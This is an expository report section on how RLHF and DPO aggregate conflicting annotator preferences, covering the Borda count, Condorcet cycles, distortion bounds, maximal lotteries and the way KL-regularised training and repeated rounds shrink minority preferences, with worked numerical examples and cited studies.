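Red won the colour election because green was also a candidate, even though nobody ranked green first. How much green helps red depends on how often green appears. Halpern and colleagues state the Borda theorem for candidates drawn from any distribution, so we can calculate this effect.

Let $g$ be the share of candidates that are green. Against green, red's win rate is 40 percentage points higher than blue's (100% against 60%). Against the other candidates, blue's is 10 points higher, if we count a colour drawn against itself as a tie. Red therefore scores higher than blue when

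$$0.4g > 0.1(1-g), \quad \text{that is, when } g > \tfrac{1}{5}$$

In a language model's training, the candidates usually come from the model. A model that has learned to avoid green supplies fewer green candidates to the next round, and once green falls below a fifth of them, blue overtakes red although no annotator has changed their mind. A minority that gains from a compromise in the first round may lose that advantage later. ("What carries over from one round to the next" covers how the candidates change.)

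Paraphrases have a similar effect. If a model writes the same green answer in ten different ways, red wins ten easy comparisons instead of one. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia and others that gives less weight to responses with many near neighbours. This correction requires choosing a measure of nearness. A measure based on topic might treat a blunt verdict and an encouraging one on the same business plan as near-duplicates, even though the annotators disagree about that difference in tone.

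### Comparisons hide how much people care

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and choose answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Training on these choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This slightly improves the answers for most users, but some low-income students never learn how they could afford college.

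Suppose that 80% of users are well off and lose 1 unit of value from a mention of the grant, while the other 20% are students who need it and gain 10 units. Mentioning the grant is worth 1.2 units per user on average, but it loses the vote by 80 to 20. It would lose by the same margin if those students gained only a tenth of a unit.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always rank responses by their average value from such comparisons, even with unlimited data, because populations that value the responses differently on average can produce identical votes. The learned ranking can be wrong even when a majority favours the more valuable response in every pair. It matches the ranking by average value when people's disagreements are independent from one response to the next and have the same spread for each, but a minority with an unusually strong interest in one kind of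 response breaks that condition.

Counting how strongly people feel isn't always an improvement. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and the Borda count gives extreme values less weight than an average would. They propose predicting a spread of scores instead of a single score, which is discussed in "Reward models that keep disagreement".

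How consistently people choose partly reveals how much they care. Someone who cares a lot will almost always make the same choice, while someone who barely cares may choose almost at random. Suppose 95% of annotators prefer encouraging answers so slightly that they pick them only 55% of the time, and the other 5% nearly always pick blunt ones. Encouraging answers then win about 52% of comparisons, rather than the 95% they would win if everyone chose consistently. If enough annotators judged each pair and only the majority vote were kept, encouraging answers would again win by a wide margin.

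Asking each annotator more than one question would help more. Halpern and colleagues report that, in some simple models, two comparisons per annotator are enough to work out the mix of preferences in the population, but one is not. The time people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

### When no set of scores fits

Majority preferences can also form a cycle, even if every annotator is consistent. Suppose one person ranks red, blue, green, another ranks green, red, blue, and a third ranks blue, green, red. Red beats blue by two votes to one, blue beats green by the same margin, and green beats red by the same margin. This is a Condorcet cycle, and it has no Condorcet winner, meaning an option that beats each of the others.

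Dong and colleagues show why scores can't represent a cycle. Suppose red beats blue, blue beats green, and green beats red, each two-thirds of the time. To fit those win rates, each winner's score would have to be 0.69 higher than the loser's, but the differences around a loop must add up to zero. The reward model's best fit is therefore to give all three colours the same score. In the experiment by Maura-Rivero and colleagues, the small random differences left by training then decided the outcome. RLHF produced a model that always answered green, although green was no more preferred overall than red or blue.

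A reward model that makes finer distinctions can encounter more cycles. Reward models usually score numerical features that a language model computes from the response. If the features don't distinguish two responses, both get the same score. Dong and colleagues proved that richer features reduce the error from lumping different responses together, but can increase the error from cycles. In their tests on synthetic data and three real datasets, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Coarse features can also disadvantage rare preferences, such as a preference for blunt answers. If the features don't distinguish blunt answers from rude ones, both get the same score, even though nearly everybody dislikes rude answers.

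### Unanimity and majorities under simpler reward models

The Borda theorem lets each response have its own score. A real reward model must also score responses that no annotator has seen, so it uses the same learned weights for all of them. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. They tested it against two requirements:

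- Pareto optimality: if every annotator prefers one response to another, it gets the higher score.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can express that ranking, the scores produce it.

Bradley–Terry training fails both requirements, even when the developer knows every annotator's complete ranking. So does a broad family of similar methods.

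The failure of Pareto optimality is more surprising, because the Borda count always satisfies it. In the proof, two camps rank three responses in opposite orders, and each response has a near-copy. Everybody prefers the near-copy of the third response to the original. But the weights that best fit the large disagreements between the camps rank the original above its near-copy, and correcting that order would worsen the fit on other comparisons by more than it would improve the fit on this one.

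Training on majority votes alone restores majority consistency in this setting. However, Ge and colleagues proved that any rule using only majority votes must sometimes go against a unanimous preference. They then constructed a rule that is majority consistent and never contradicts a unanimous preference. It fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the response that beats the most rivals among those the weighted sum can place there. They present their results as theory and did not aim to outperform existing training methods. Dong and colleagues report a simpler repair from 2026 by Hollender and Kraiczy, who change the weights of the comparisons in the Bradley–Terry loss.

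Neither requirement protects a minority. Pareto optimality applies only when nobody disagrees, and majority consistency would have made red lose even though 40% wanted it to win.

### How much average value can training lose?

Distortion is the usual measure of how bad the trained policy can be if comparisons can't reveal what people value most on average. It is the highest average value any policy could achieve, divided by the average value the trained policy achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means people may get half the value they could have had.

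*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) works this out for language models. It assumes that each person values each response between 0 and 1 and chooses between responses according to a Bradley–Terry model, with scores equal to that person's values multiplied by a number η. A larger η means that people more reliably choose the response they value more. (The paper calls this number β, but this report uses β for the weight of the penalty.) At η = 5, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time.

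If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion much below η/2 when η is large. At η = 5 this limit is about 2.5, and a minority of 5% is enough to reach it. Suppose the minority values one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the other 95% value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.021. The majority barely cares, so its choices are nearly random, and the special response wins half of its comparisons, as does every other response. The special response is therefore indistinguishable from the others in the votes, even though its average value is two and a half times theirs.

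RLHF can do worse than this limit. Gölz and colleagues showed that, with no penalty for moving away from the reference model, its distortion is at least about η for large η and at most of order η². In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) lowered the upper bound to about η, within a factor of two of the best possible. They found the same upper bound for the Copeland rule. By this worst-case measure, choosing the majority's favourite loses no more average value than choosing the compromise.

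When the policy must stay near the reference model, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with η. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three responses. Almost everyone loves the first, likes the second a little and gets nothing from the third. A tiny minority loves the third and gets nothing from the others. Nearly all comparisons involve the first response, but the reference model almost never produces it, so the policy can't move far towards it and is left with the other two. The reward model has scored these mainly by how often they beat the first response. The third does so slightly more often because the minority loves it, and RLHF puts nearly all of the output on it. At η = 10, a minority of two people in ten thousand is enough to cause this, at everyone else's expense. Gölz and colleagues also found that the distortion can grow without limit if the two responses in each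 comparison aren't drawn independently.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reached a more favourable verdict on RLHF in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. They studied RLHF with reward clipping, which limits how extreme the scores can get, and traced the exponential loss to the mismatch between the responses that annotators compare and those that the reference model produces. If $B$ is the largest difference between a response's log-probabilities under these two distributions, the distortion in a representative case grows roughly in proportion to η$B$. With no mismatch, the distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. The paper's lay summary concludes that diverse user preferences alone don't usually cause RLHF to break down.

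These results are compatible because Gölz and colleagues left open the case without a mismatch. Which result applies depends on how a developer collects comparisons. A first round that samples responses from the reference model has no mismatch. The mismatch can grow if later rounds sample from newer models but keep the original reference model. Anchoring the policy to that reference model could then make the reward model a worse guide to average value.

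### Why a good average doesn't protect a minority

Suppose 95% of users value encouraging answers at 1 and blunt ones at 0, and the other 5% have the opposite values. A policy that always encourages gives the minority a value of 0, but its average value across all users is 0.95. That is the highest average possible for a policy that treats all users alike, so the policy's distortion is 1.

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out that guarantees for the whole population don't extend to groups within it. They developed a method that gives different groups different mixtures of answers, with a separate guarantee for each group. In one test, they used people's ratings of four coffees and trained on one simulated comparison per person. For the worst-served group, the best single mixture of coffees was worth 1.28 times what a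 standard method gave it, and 1.08 times what the new method gave it.

The developer must define the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to. Small groups also require more data. For the same accuracy, a group of 5% needs about ten times as many annotators overall as a group of 50%. The method could help people who have told a chatbot that they want blunt answers, but it can't do much for preferences that nobody has recorded.

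### Maximal lotteries

Gölz and colleagues found that another method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible distortion. Instead of fitting scores, it trains a policy so that no rival policy would win more than half of the comparisons against it. Without a penalty for leaving the reference model, the result is a maximal lottery, a voting rule that picks a winner at random with carefully chosen probabilities. Formally, a maximal lottery is a distribution $p$ such that, for every other distribution $p'$,

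$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p,\; y'\sim p'}\left[P(y \text{ beats } y') - P(y' \text{ beats } y)\right] \geq 0$$

A rule that mixes its answers might seem bound to give minorities a share. Working it out for several populations shows otherwise:

| Annotators' rankings | Highest Borda count | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 60% blue, red, green; 40% red, green, blue | Red | Blue 100% |
| A third each: red, blue, green; green, red, blue; blue, green, red | Three-way tie | A third each |
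| 95% encouraging, blunt; 5% blunt, encouraging | Encouraging | Encouraging 100% |
| 48% gushing, balanced, blunt; 47% the reverse; 5% balanced first | Balanced | Balanced 100% |
| 48% red, blue, green; 47% blue, green, red; 5% green, red, blue | Blue | Red 90%, green 6%, blue 4% |

If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it. Red, the favourite of 40%, no longer wins as it did under the Borda count, and bluntness, which 5% like, is never chosen. Maura-Rivero and colleagues saw the results in the first two rows when they trained Gemma with a method from this family. On the first population, the model nearly always answered blue, and on the second it gave each colour about a third of the time.

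Among these situations, the lottery mixes its answers only in a cycle, and even then the probabilities don't follow the sizes of the groups. With three candidates in a cycle, each one's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. In the last row, the 5% who like green best get it 6% of the time, while the 47% who like blue best get it only 4% of the time. If slightly more than 2% of annotators switched from preferring green over red to the reverse, red would beat both rivals and be chosen every time, so the minority would lose its 6%.

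In practice, the penalty for diverging from the reference model keeps some probability on the losing responses under either method. How much remains after RLHF depends on the exponent 1/β, which is explained in "How one round of optimisation enlarges a majority".

### A rule that gives five percent its five percent

Random dictatorship is a much simpler lottery that picks one annotator at random and gives that person's favourite response. If annotators know their favourites, a group of 5% gets its favourite 5% of the time, whatever the others think of it. The rule also gives nobody a reason to lie about their preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), which examines losses participant by participant, uses random dictatorship as the main example of a rule with this property.

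Random dictatorship sacrifices average value. Alipour and Goyal proved that its distortion grows in proportion to the number of candidates. For example, suppose everyone benefits slightly from the same one of 100 responses and not at all from the rest. People who barely care choose their favourites almost at random, so random dictatorship picks the useful response only about 1% of the time. With enough annotators, either the Borda count or a maximal lottery would find it, because small preferences for the same response add up. Giving each group a share in proportion to its size loses some of that pooling, at least when each decision is made separately. "Whether fairness in every round protects minorities in the long run" covers rules that share out many decisions together.

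## How one round of optimisation enlarges a majority

The reward model's scores combine the annotators' conflicting judgments, but how often the trained model gives each answer also depends on the optimisation step. If 80% of annotators prefer an encouraging answer to a blunt one, the optimal policy under common settings gives the encouraging answer 99.9999% of the time, rather than about 80%.

### The odds formula

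Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, one encouraging and one blunt, and a fraction $p$ of judgments favours the encouraging one. In the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model, the encouraging response scores $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ higher than the blunt one. Let $a$ be the blunt response's share of the policy's output, and $a_{\text{ref}}$ its share of the reference model's output.

Shifting a little probability from the encouraging response to the blunt one lowers the average reward, at a rate equal to the lead. If the policy is already more encouraging than the reference model, the shift also reduces the penalty, at the rate

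$$\beta\left[\log\frac{1-a}{a}-\log\frac{1-a_{\text{ref}}}{a_{\text{ref}}}\right]$$

At the optimum the two rates are equal, since otherwise a small shift one way or the other would improve the objective. Equating them and removing the logarithms gives

$$\frac{1-a}{a}=\frac{1-a_{\text{ref}}}{a_{\text{ref}}}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The policy's odds equal the reference model's odds multiplied by the odds among the judgments raised to the power 1/β. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi et al., 2024) proves this for both RLHF and DPO, assuming perfect optimisation, access to the true proportions of judgments, and preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry model.

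If the reference model gives both responses equally often, the blunt response ends up with these shares:

| Split of judgments | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | 49% | 48% | 40% | 1.8% |
| 60 to 40 | 40% | 31% | 1.7% | practically 0 |
| 80 to 20 | 20% | 5.9% | 0.0001% | practically 0 |
| 95 to 5 | 5% | 0.28% | practically 0 | practically 0 |

In the bottom row, where β is 0.1, about one response in six trillion is blunt. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which means a power between 10 and 100. In their example survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, 55% choose a higher minimum wage, and 20%, 15% and 10% choose three other policies. With a β of 0.1 and a reference model that gives all four policies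 equal probability, the three less popular policies would together make up about 0.004% of the output, although 45% of respondents chose them.

How strongly a given β restrains optimisation depends on the size of the rewards. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that with a β of 0.001, a reward difference of only 0.1 makes one response about $10^{43}$ times likelier than another that was equally likely under the reference model. Responses with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the reference model, whatever β is, so optimisation doesn't erode a preference on which annotators split evenly.

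Optimisation increases the share of the response with the highest score, which need not be the majority's favourite. In the earlier example with gushing, balanced and blunt answers, if the reference model produces the three equally often and β is 0.1, balanced answers make up about 57% of the output after optimisation, although only 5% rank them first.

### When the reference model already leans one way

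A β of 1 reproduces the split among annotators only if the reference model gives both kinds of answer equally often. Suppose 5% of annotators prefer blunt answers and the reference model already matches them, giving blunt answers 5% of the time. Training multiplies the model's 19 to 1 odds against a blunt answer by the annotators' 19 to 1, and the blunt share falls to 0.28%. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, stress that this happens even if the reward model captures people's preferences perfectly.

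With two responses, then, the erosion argument's second premise holds in its strict form, $f(a)<a$. A response that loses most of its comparisons has its odds multiplied by a number below 1, whatever its starting share. A large β makes the loss small, so at a β of 10 the blunt share falls only from 5% to 3.8%. But a penalty this strong also means that training barely moves the model toward what most annotators want. If 60% of annotators want a response that the reference model gives 1% of the time, a β of 10 raises its share to 1.04%, while a β of 0.1 raises it to 37%.

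Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case where training virtually disregards minority preferences. Their main example is a reference model that gives one of two responses a probability of zero. The trained policy also gives that response zero, even if every annotator prefers it, because the formula multiplies the reference probability. Real models rarely assign exactly zero, and a response that starts near zero can recover if most annotators favour it and β is small. A response that only a minority favours can't recover at any β, because the formula always lowers its odds.

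Xiao and colleagues also show that changing the penalty doesn't remove the problem. KL belongs to a family of measures called f-divergences, and with any of them the reference model's probability remains a factor in the optimal policy. The choice still affects how much a minority loses. Forward KL, for example, measures the distance from the reference model to the policy instead of the reverse. GX-Chen and colleagues give its optimal policy as

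$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)}$$

where Λ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. For an 80 to 20 split with an even reference model and a β of 0.1, this leaves the minority 3.5% instead of 0.0001%. That is a large improvement but still far from 20%, and a losing response that starts near zero stays there. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the strength of the penalty and the relative sizes of the rewards usually matter more than the direction of the KL.

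Xiao and colleagues tested whether reference models are lopsided in practice by sampling two responses to each prompt from two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. One response was usually far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. The researchers suggest that length may explain this, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words) and so shrinks quickly as the text gets longer.

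This imbalance is weak evidence that the models neglect any group's preferences, because two blunt answers of different lengths would show it too. A model can also give blunt answers 5% of the time while each wording has only a tiny probability, because that 5% is spread over thousands of wordings.

### Preference-matching regularisation

Xiao and colleagues looked for a penalty that would make the policy reproduce the reward model's preferences exactly. They wrote down the condition for an optimal policy, required the solution to be proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$, and obtained a differential equation for the penalty. Apart from terms that don't affect the result, it has only one solution, which gives the objective

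$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)-\log\pi(y\mid x)\right]$$

The average of $-\log\pi$ is the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. The objective no longer includes a reference model or a β to set. With two responses and an 80 to 20 split, the optimal policy gives the minority's response 20% of the time.

The plain version of preference matching produced poor text. Xiao and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a text's words are easier to predict from the words before them. OPT-1.3B scored 2,344 after preference matching and about 7 after standard RLHF. One Llama-2-7B sample ended up repeating the word "thank". This probably happened because nearly all possible strings of tokens are nonsense, and the reward model, which learned from comparisons of sensible text, may not score nonsense low enough. Without a reference model, nothing else keeps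 the policy from producing it.

Their conditional version uses the entropy term only for text whose probability under the reference model is at least some threshold τ, and brings back the usual penalty for the rest:

$$\begin{cases} r(x,y)-\log\pi(y\mid x) & \text{if } \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\ge\tau\\[4pt] r(x,y)-\log\dfrac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

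To test it, they measured the gap, as a KL divergence, between the policy's relative probabilities for two sampled responses and the reward model's preference between them. At a β of 1, the gap for Llama-2-7B was 2.23 after standard RLHF and 1.57 with τ at 0.3. Perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.6, and the average response more than doubled in length. For OPT-1.3B, the gap shrank by about a quarter at a β of 1 and by 41%, the best result, at a β of 0.1. But the target in these experiments was the reward divided by β, so at 0.1 the policy was matching a majority that the division had already enlarged.

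These tests don't show that any minority kept its output share. The conditional version even lowered output entropy in most settings, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to its concentration on text above the threshold. The method also reproduces the reward model's compromises. In the election among red, blue and green, perfect preference matching would produce green about 11% of the time, although nobody ranked it first.

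### Soft Preference Learning

Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but separate two things that the KL penalty does at once. KL equals the cross-entropy between the policy and the reference model, which is high when the policy produces text that is improbable under the reference model, minus the policy's own entropy. Standard training multiplies both by β. Soft Preference Learning gives entropy its own weight, $w$:

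$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]+w\,H(\pi)-\beta\,H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $H(\pi)$ is the entropy and $H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ the cross-entropy. For two responses, the optimal odds become

$$\frac{1-a}{a}=\left(\frac{1-a_{\text{ref}}}{a_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\beta/w}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/w}$$

When the entropy weight equals β, this is the standard formula. When it equals 1, the formula uses the annotators' odds unchanged, and a small β gives the reference model little influence. Suppose 5% of annotators like blunt answers and the reference model gives them 1% of the time. With an entropy weight of 1 and a β of 0.1, one round raises the share of blunt answers to 3.2%. This is still below 5%, but the share has grown rather than eroded. Standard training from the same start would practically eliminate blunt answers.

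Developers can implement Soft Preference Learning with a small change to the DPO loss. Slocum and colleagues used it to train Mistral-7B-Instruct and compared the result with ordinary DPO at higher sampling temperatures, which make the choice of each token more random. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity on all nine pairs of measures they plotted. At a temperature of 1.4, DPO's answers often broke down into fragments of code and foreign words, while the new method's answers stayed mostly coherent with an entropy weight of twice β.

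They also had the models respond 32 times to each of 60 statements from the Political Compass, an online quiz about political views, and had another model rate how far each response agreed with the statement. The new method produced a wider spread of opinions than standard DPO. The responses were not compared with the views of a real population, so the result shows more political variety but not that any group's views appeared in proportion to its size.

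Setting the entropy weight to twice β also falls well short of making output proportional. With an even reference model and a β of 0.1, the formula gives a 20% minority about 0.1% of the output, which is a thousand times its share under standard training but only 1/200 of its share among annotators.

### Sharpening as a way of removing noise

Enlarging majorities can be useful. If one annotator in five picks the wrong answer to a sum by mistake, a policy that reproduces the 80 to 20 split will be wrong a fifth of the time. Raising the odds to a high power removes nearly all of these errors, much as a majority vote would. Slocum and colleagues use this argument to explain why quality drops when the entropy weight is large. Annotators disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the chat dataset, and Slocum and colleagues cite work attributing much of that disagreement to random noise. (The evidence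 on noise is in "Whether annotator disagreement reflects preferences or noise".) Their best results came from entropy weights between β and 1.

Their mathematics tests show where flatter output costs accuracy. They trained a Mistral model with each method and let it attempt each problem up to 128 times, counting the problem as solved if any attempt was right. These are the results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with a β of 0.1 and an entropy weight of 0.11:

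| Problems | DPO, 1 attempt | Soft Preference Learning, 1 attempt | DPO, 128 attempts | Soft Preference Learning, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 34.2% | 24.3% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Medium | 9.0% | 5.8% | 85.3% | 81.1% |
| Hard | 1.4% | 1.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

On easy problems with one attempt, which is closest to how most people use a chatbot, the flatter policy solved almost a third fewer. It did better only on hard problems with many attempts, where trying different approaches helps. Accuracy fell long before the output was close to proportional, since an entropy weight of 0.11 would still leave a 20% minority with only about 0.0003% of the output. But on multiple-choice questions of fact, entropy weights slightly above β gave both higher accuracy and better-calibrated probabilities than DPO.

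Sums have right answers, though, so these results don't show how much would be lost by giving blunt advice 5% of the time. Xiao and colleagues want preference matching only for prompts where the answer depends on opinion. That would avoid much of the loss in accuracy, but someone would have to sort the prompts, because the comparisons alone don't show whether an annotator made a mistake or had a different preference. Retesting annotators and discarding unreliable judgments before training would reduce the noise without enlarging every majority.

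Xiao and colleagues also mention that dividing the scores by β can correct a reward model whose leads are the wrong size. This is a reason to use a small β only if the leads are too small. Reward models often overfit their comparisons, which tends to make the leads too large, and correcting that requires a β above 1.

### How far real training falls short of the formula

The formula describes a perfectly optimised policy, but Chen and colleagues found that real policies fall far short of this. They measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to the response annotators preferred than to the one they rejected. Four open chat models, including Llama 2 Chat and Gemma, did so for 40 to 42% of pairs, or 53 to 54% after a correction for length. A perfectly optimised model would typically have done so for 73 to 99%.

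DPO can reduce its loss without reversing any ranking. If the rejected response starts out a thousand times likelier than the preferred one, cutting that to a hundred times lowers the loss, but the model still gives the rejected response far more often. Chen and colleagues followed three small models through training. In the run they describe in most detail, fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs had changed order by the point where further training would overfit.

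A single round therefore probably reduces a minority's share by much less than the table of shares suggests. Stopping training early helps for the same reason, but as Xiao and colleagues note, it does not change the training target. Another round could move the policy closer to that target ("What carries over from one round to the next" covers when it does).

Imperfect training can also make the concentration worse. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that can't represent the ideal mixture of valid answers. With a small β, the best policy the model can represent may put nearly all its probability on one valid answer, even though the ideal policy would keep many. This is a qualitative prediction about tasks with right and wrong answers, and it doesn't estimate how much a minority would lose.

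*No Preference Left Behind* (2024) used DPO to train GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B on conflicting preferences. As expected, the score margin in favour of the responses that the majority chose widened steadily. The margin for the minority's choices was negative, meaning that the rejected response scored higher, and it became more negative as training continued.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, provide the most direct test. They took US survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They built training sets in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%, and trained three models of seven or eight billion parameters. Every model began with supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate example answers. Some then went through DPO, GRPO (a form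 of reinforcement learning that compares several sampled answers to the same question), or both.

All five training sequences exaggerated the imbalance on questions the training had covered. Supervised fine-tuning did too, although it has no exponent and would ideally copy the mix. So the odds formula can't fully explain why majorities grow. Sequences that ended with GRPO exaggerated least, possibly because once most sampled answers agree, their rewards hardly differ and leave little to learn from.

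One result from Liu and colleagues fits the formula well. With a balanced training set, the annotators' odds are 1 to 1, so the policy should keep the reference model's odds. When they gave models a strong partisan lean and then applied DPO with balanced data, the lean mostly stayed. Removing an extreme lean took a clear majority of examples from the other side. For a model that starts at 99 to 1, the formula with a β of 0.1 gives a required majority of 61%. A second round of supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, removed the lean with a roughly balanced set.

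The exaggeration also depended on how the models answered. When they reasoned before choosing an option, the balance of their answers stayed close to that of the training examples.

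## What carries over from one round to the next

The odds formula describes a single round. A minority's losses compound only if the next round builds on the results of the last. Four things can carry over between rounds: the starting weights (the numbers inside the network), the reference model, the responses to be judged, and the people or programs that judge them. Developers reset some of these and keep others, so the amount of compounding can range from none to a great deal.

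### Moving and fixed reference models

Suppose again that a prompt has one encouraging and one blunt response, and that a fraction $p$ of judgments favours the encouraging one. Assume that this split never changes and that every round reaches its optimum. Let $o_t=(1-a_t)/a_t$ be the odds against a blunt answer after round $t$. If the developer makes the latest model the reference model in each round, every round multiplies the odds by the same factor:

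$$o_{t+1}=o_t\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}\quad\text{and so}\quad o_T=o_0\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{T/\beta}$$

The log-odds therefore change by the same amount in every round, and $T$ rounds at β produce the same policy as one round at β/$T$. For example, five rounds at a β of 0.5 are equivalent to one round at 0.1.

If the developer instead fits every round afresh against the original model, then

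$$o_T=o_0\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}\quad\text{for every } T$$

The second round solves the same problem as the first and produces the same policy, so the minority's share stays at its first-round value.

Both results are derived here from the odds formula, not measured in trained models. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, proved the moving-reference rule for training on answers that a program can check. Their theorem covers a single agreed reward, but the formula above applies it to annotators who disagree.

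For a 60 to 40 split and a model that starts out giving both answers equally often, the minority's output share is:

| Rounds completed | Fixed reference, β = 1 | Moving reference, β = 1 | Moving reference, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 40% | 31% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 40% | 23% | 0.0005% |
| 4 | 40% | 16.5% | practically 0 |
| 5 | 40% | 12% | practically 0 |

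With a β of 0.1, the minority loses 48 of its 50 percentage points in the first round, whether or not the reference model moves afterwards. The second round still matters to anyone who wants blunt answers, because it cuts their frequency from one in 59 to one in 3,300. But repetition isn't the main cause of the loss, since most of it happens in the first round.

Repetition matters most when each round changes the model only slightly. With a β of 1, someone testing the model after the first round would find the minority at 40%, exactly its share of the annotators, and might conclude that the method is fair. Four more rounds reduce the minority to 12%. It is therefore hard to judge the effect from the number of rounds without knowing β. Ten rounds at a β of 1 produce the same result as one round at 0.1.

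### Starting weights

Real training usually stops well short of the optimum, as Chen and colleagues found, and then the starting weights matter as well. Suppose β is 0.1 and each round covers only a quarter of the distance, measured in log-odds, between its starting point and its optimum. With the same 60 to 40 split and even start, the minority's share becomes:

| Training starts from | Reference model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | In the long run |
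|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Original model | 27% | 27% | 27% | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| Latest model | Original model | 27% | 15% | 9% | 6% | 4% | 1.7% |
| Latest model | Latest model | 27% | 12% | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | towards zero |

In the middle row, the minority loses ground in every round although the reference model never moves. The later rounds are completing what the first one left unfinished. A fixed reference model does stop the decline eventually, but at these settings it stops at 1.7%, which is little comfort to someone who wants a blunt answer. (For experiments that compare restarting with continuing, see "What experiments on language models show about repeated training".)

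### Why developers move the reference model

There are good reasons to replace the reference model, even though keeping it fixed seems safer. A strong penalty for moving away from a fixed reference limits improvement, and Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that a weak penalty can let training move away from the best response. In their example, the original model gives the best response at least one time in six. Basic reinforcement learning then makes that response extremely rare while the average reward keeps rising, because the policy first moves towards a response that is good but not the best. Recovering can take exponentially many training steps.

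When the reference model is updated each round, a strong penalty can keep each improvement small and reliable, and these improvements add up until the policy reaches the highest reward. Huang and colleagues proved that if each round comes close enough to its optimum, then for most prompts the model from every round gives the best response at least half as often as the original model did.

This guarantee helps preserve some rare responses but not others. If nearly everyone would like a blunt answer best but the model seldom gives one, resetting the reference model helps preserve it. If the blunt answer scores second, the same procedure drives its share towards zero, since a policy with the highest possible reward never gives it. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) reports a related result for DPO, in which repeated rounds with the current policy as the reference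 model bring the policy steadily closer to the optimum that the preferences imply.

Moving the reference model also carries mistakes forward. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, ran three rounds of DPO on a small Llama model, using preferences from a reward model with 10% of them reversed at random. Answer quality peaked after the second round and fell in the third. As a remedy, they merged the models from all the rounds so far, including the original, and used the result as the next reference model. The final model's answers beat those of the original fine-tuned model 63% of the time when the merging weights could concentrate on a single model, and 68% of the time when the weights had to be spread more evenly.

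A merged reference model should also slow erosion. If merging gave every past model equal weight and simply averaged their log-odds, which is a simplification, the log-odds after $T$ rounds would be

$$1+\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{3}+\dots+\tfrac{1}{T}$$

times their first-round value, for a model that starts out even. In the 60 to 40 example with a β of 1, the minority would still have 28% of the output after five rounds, compared with 12% under an ordinary moving reference. But this sum grows without limit, so the decline would get slower and slower without ever stopping.

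### Fewer chances to vote for a rare response

Annotators can only vote for responses they see. If the model gives a type of response 1% of the time, that type appears in about 4% of sets of four sampled responses. If 5% of annotators favour it, only about 20 in 10,000 judgments come from a supporter who has the chance to choose it. If the model gave that type of response 20% of the time, there would be almost 300.

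This thinning of evidence has mixed effects on a minority, because the majority also gets fewer chances to vote against the rare response. If that response never appears in the sample, training does not directly make it less likely. Thinning may therefore slow the last stage of erosion. It has no effect in the two-response formula, which assumes unlimited comparisons.

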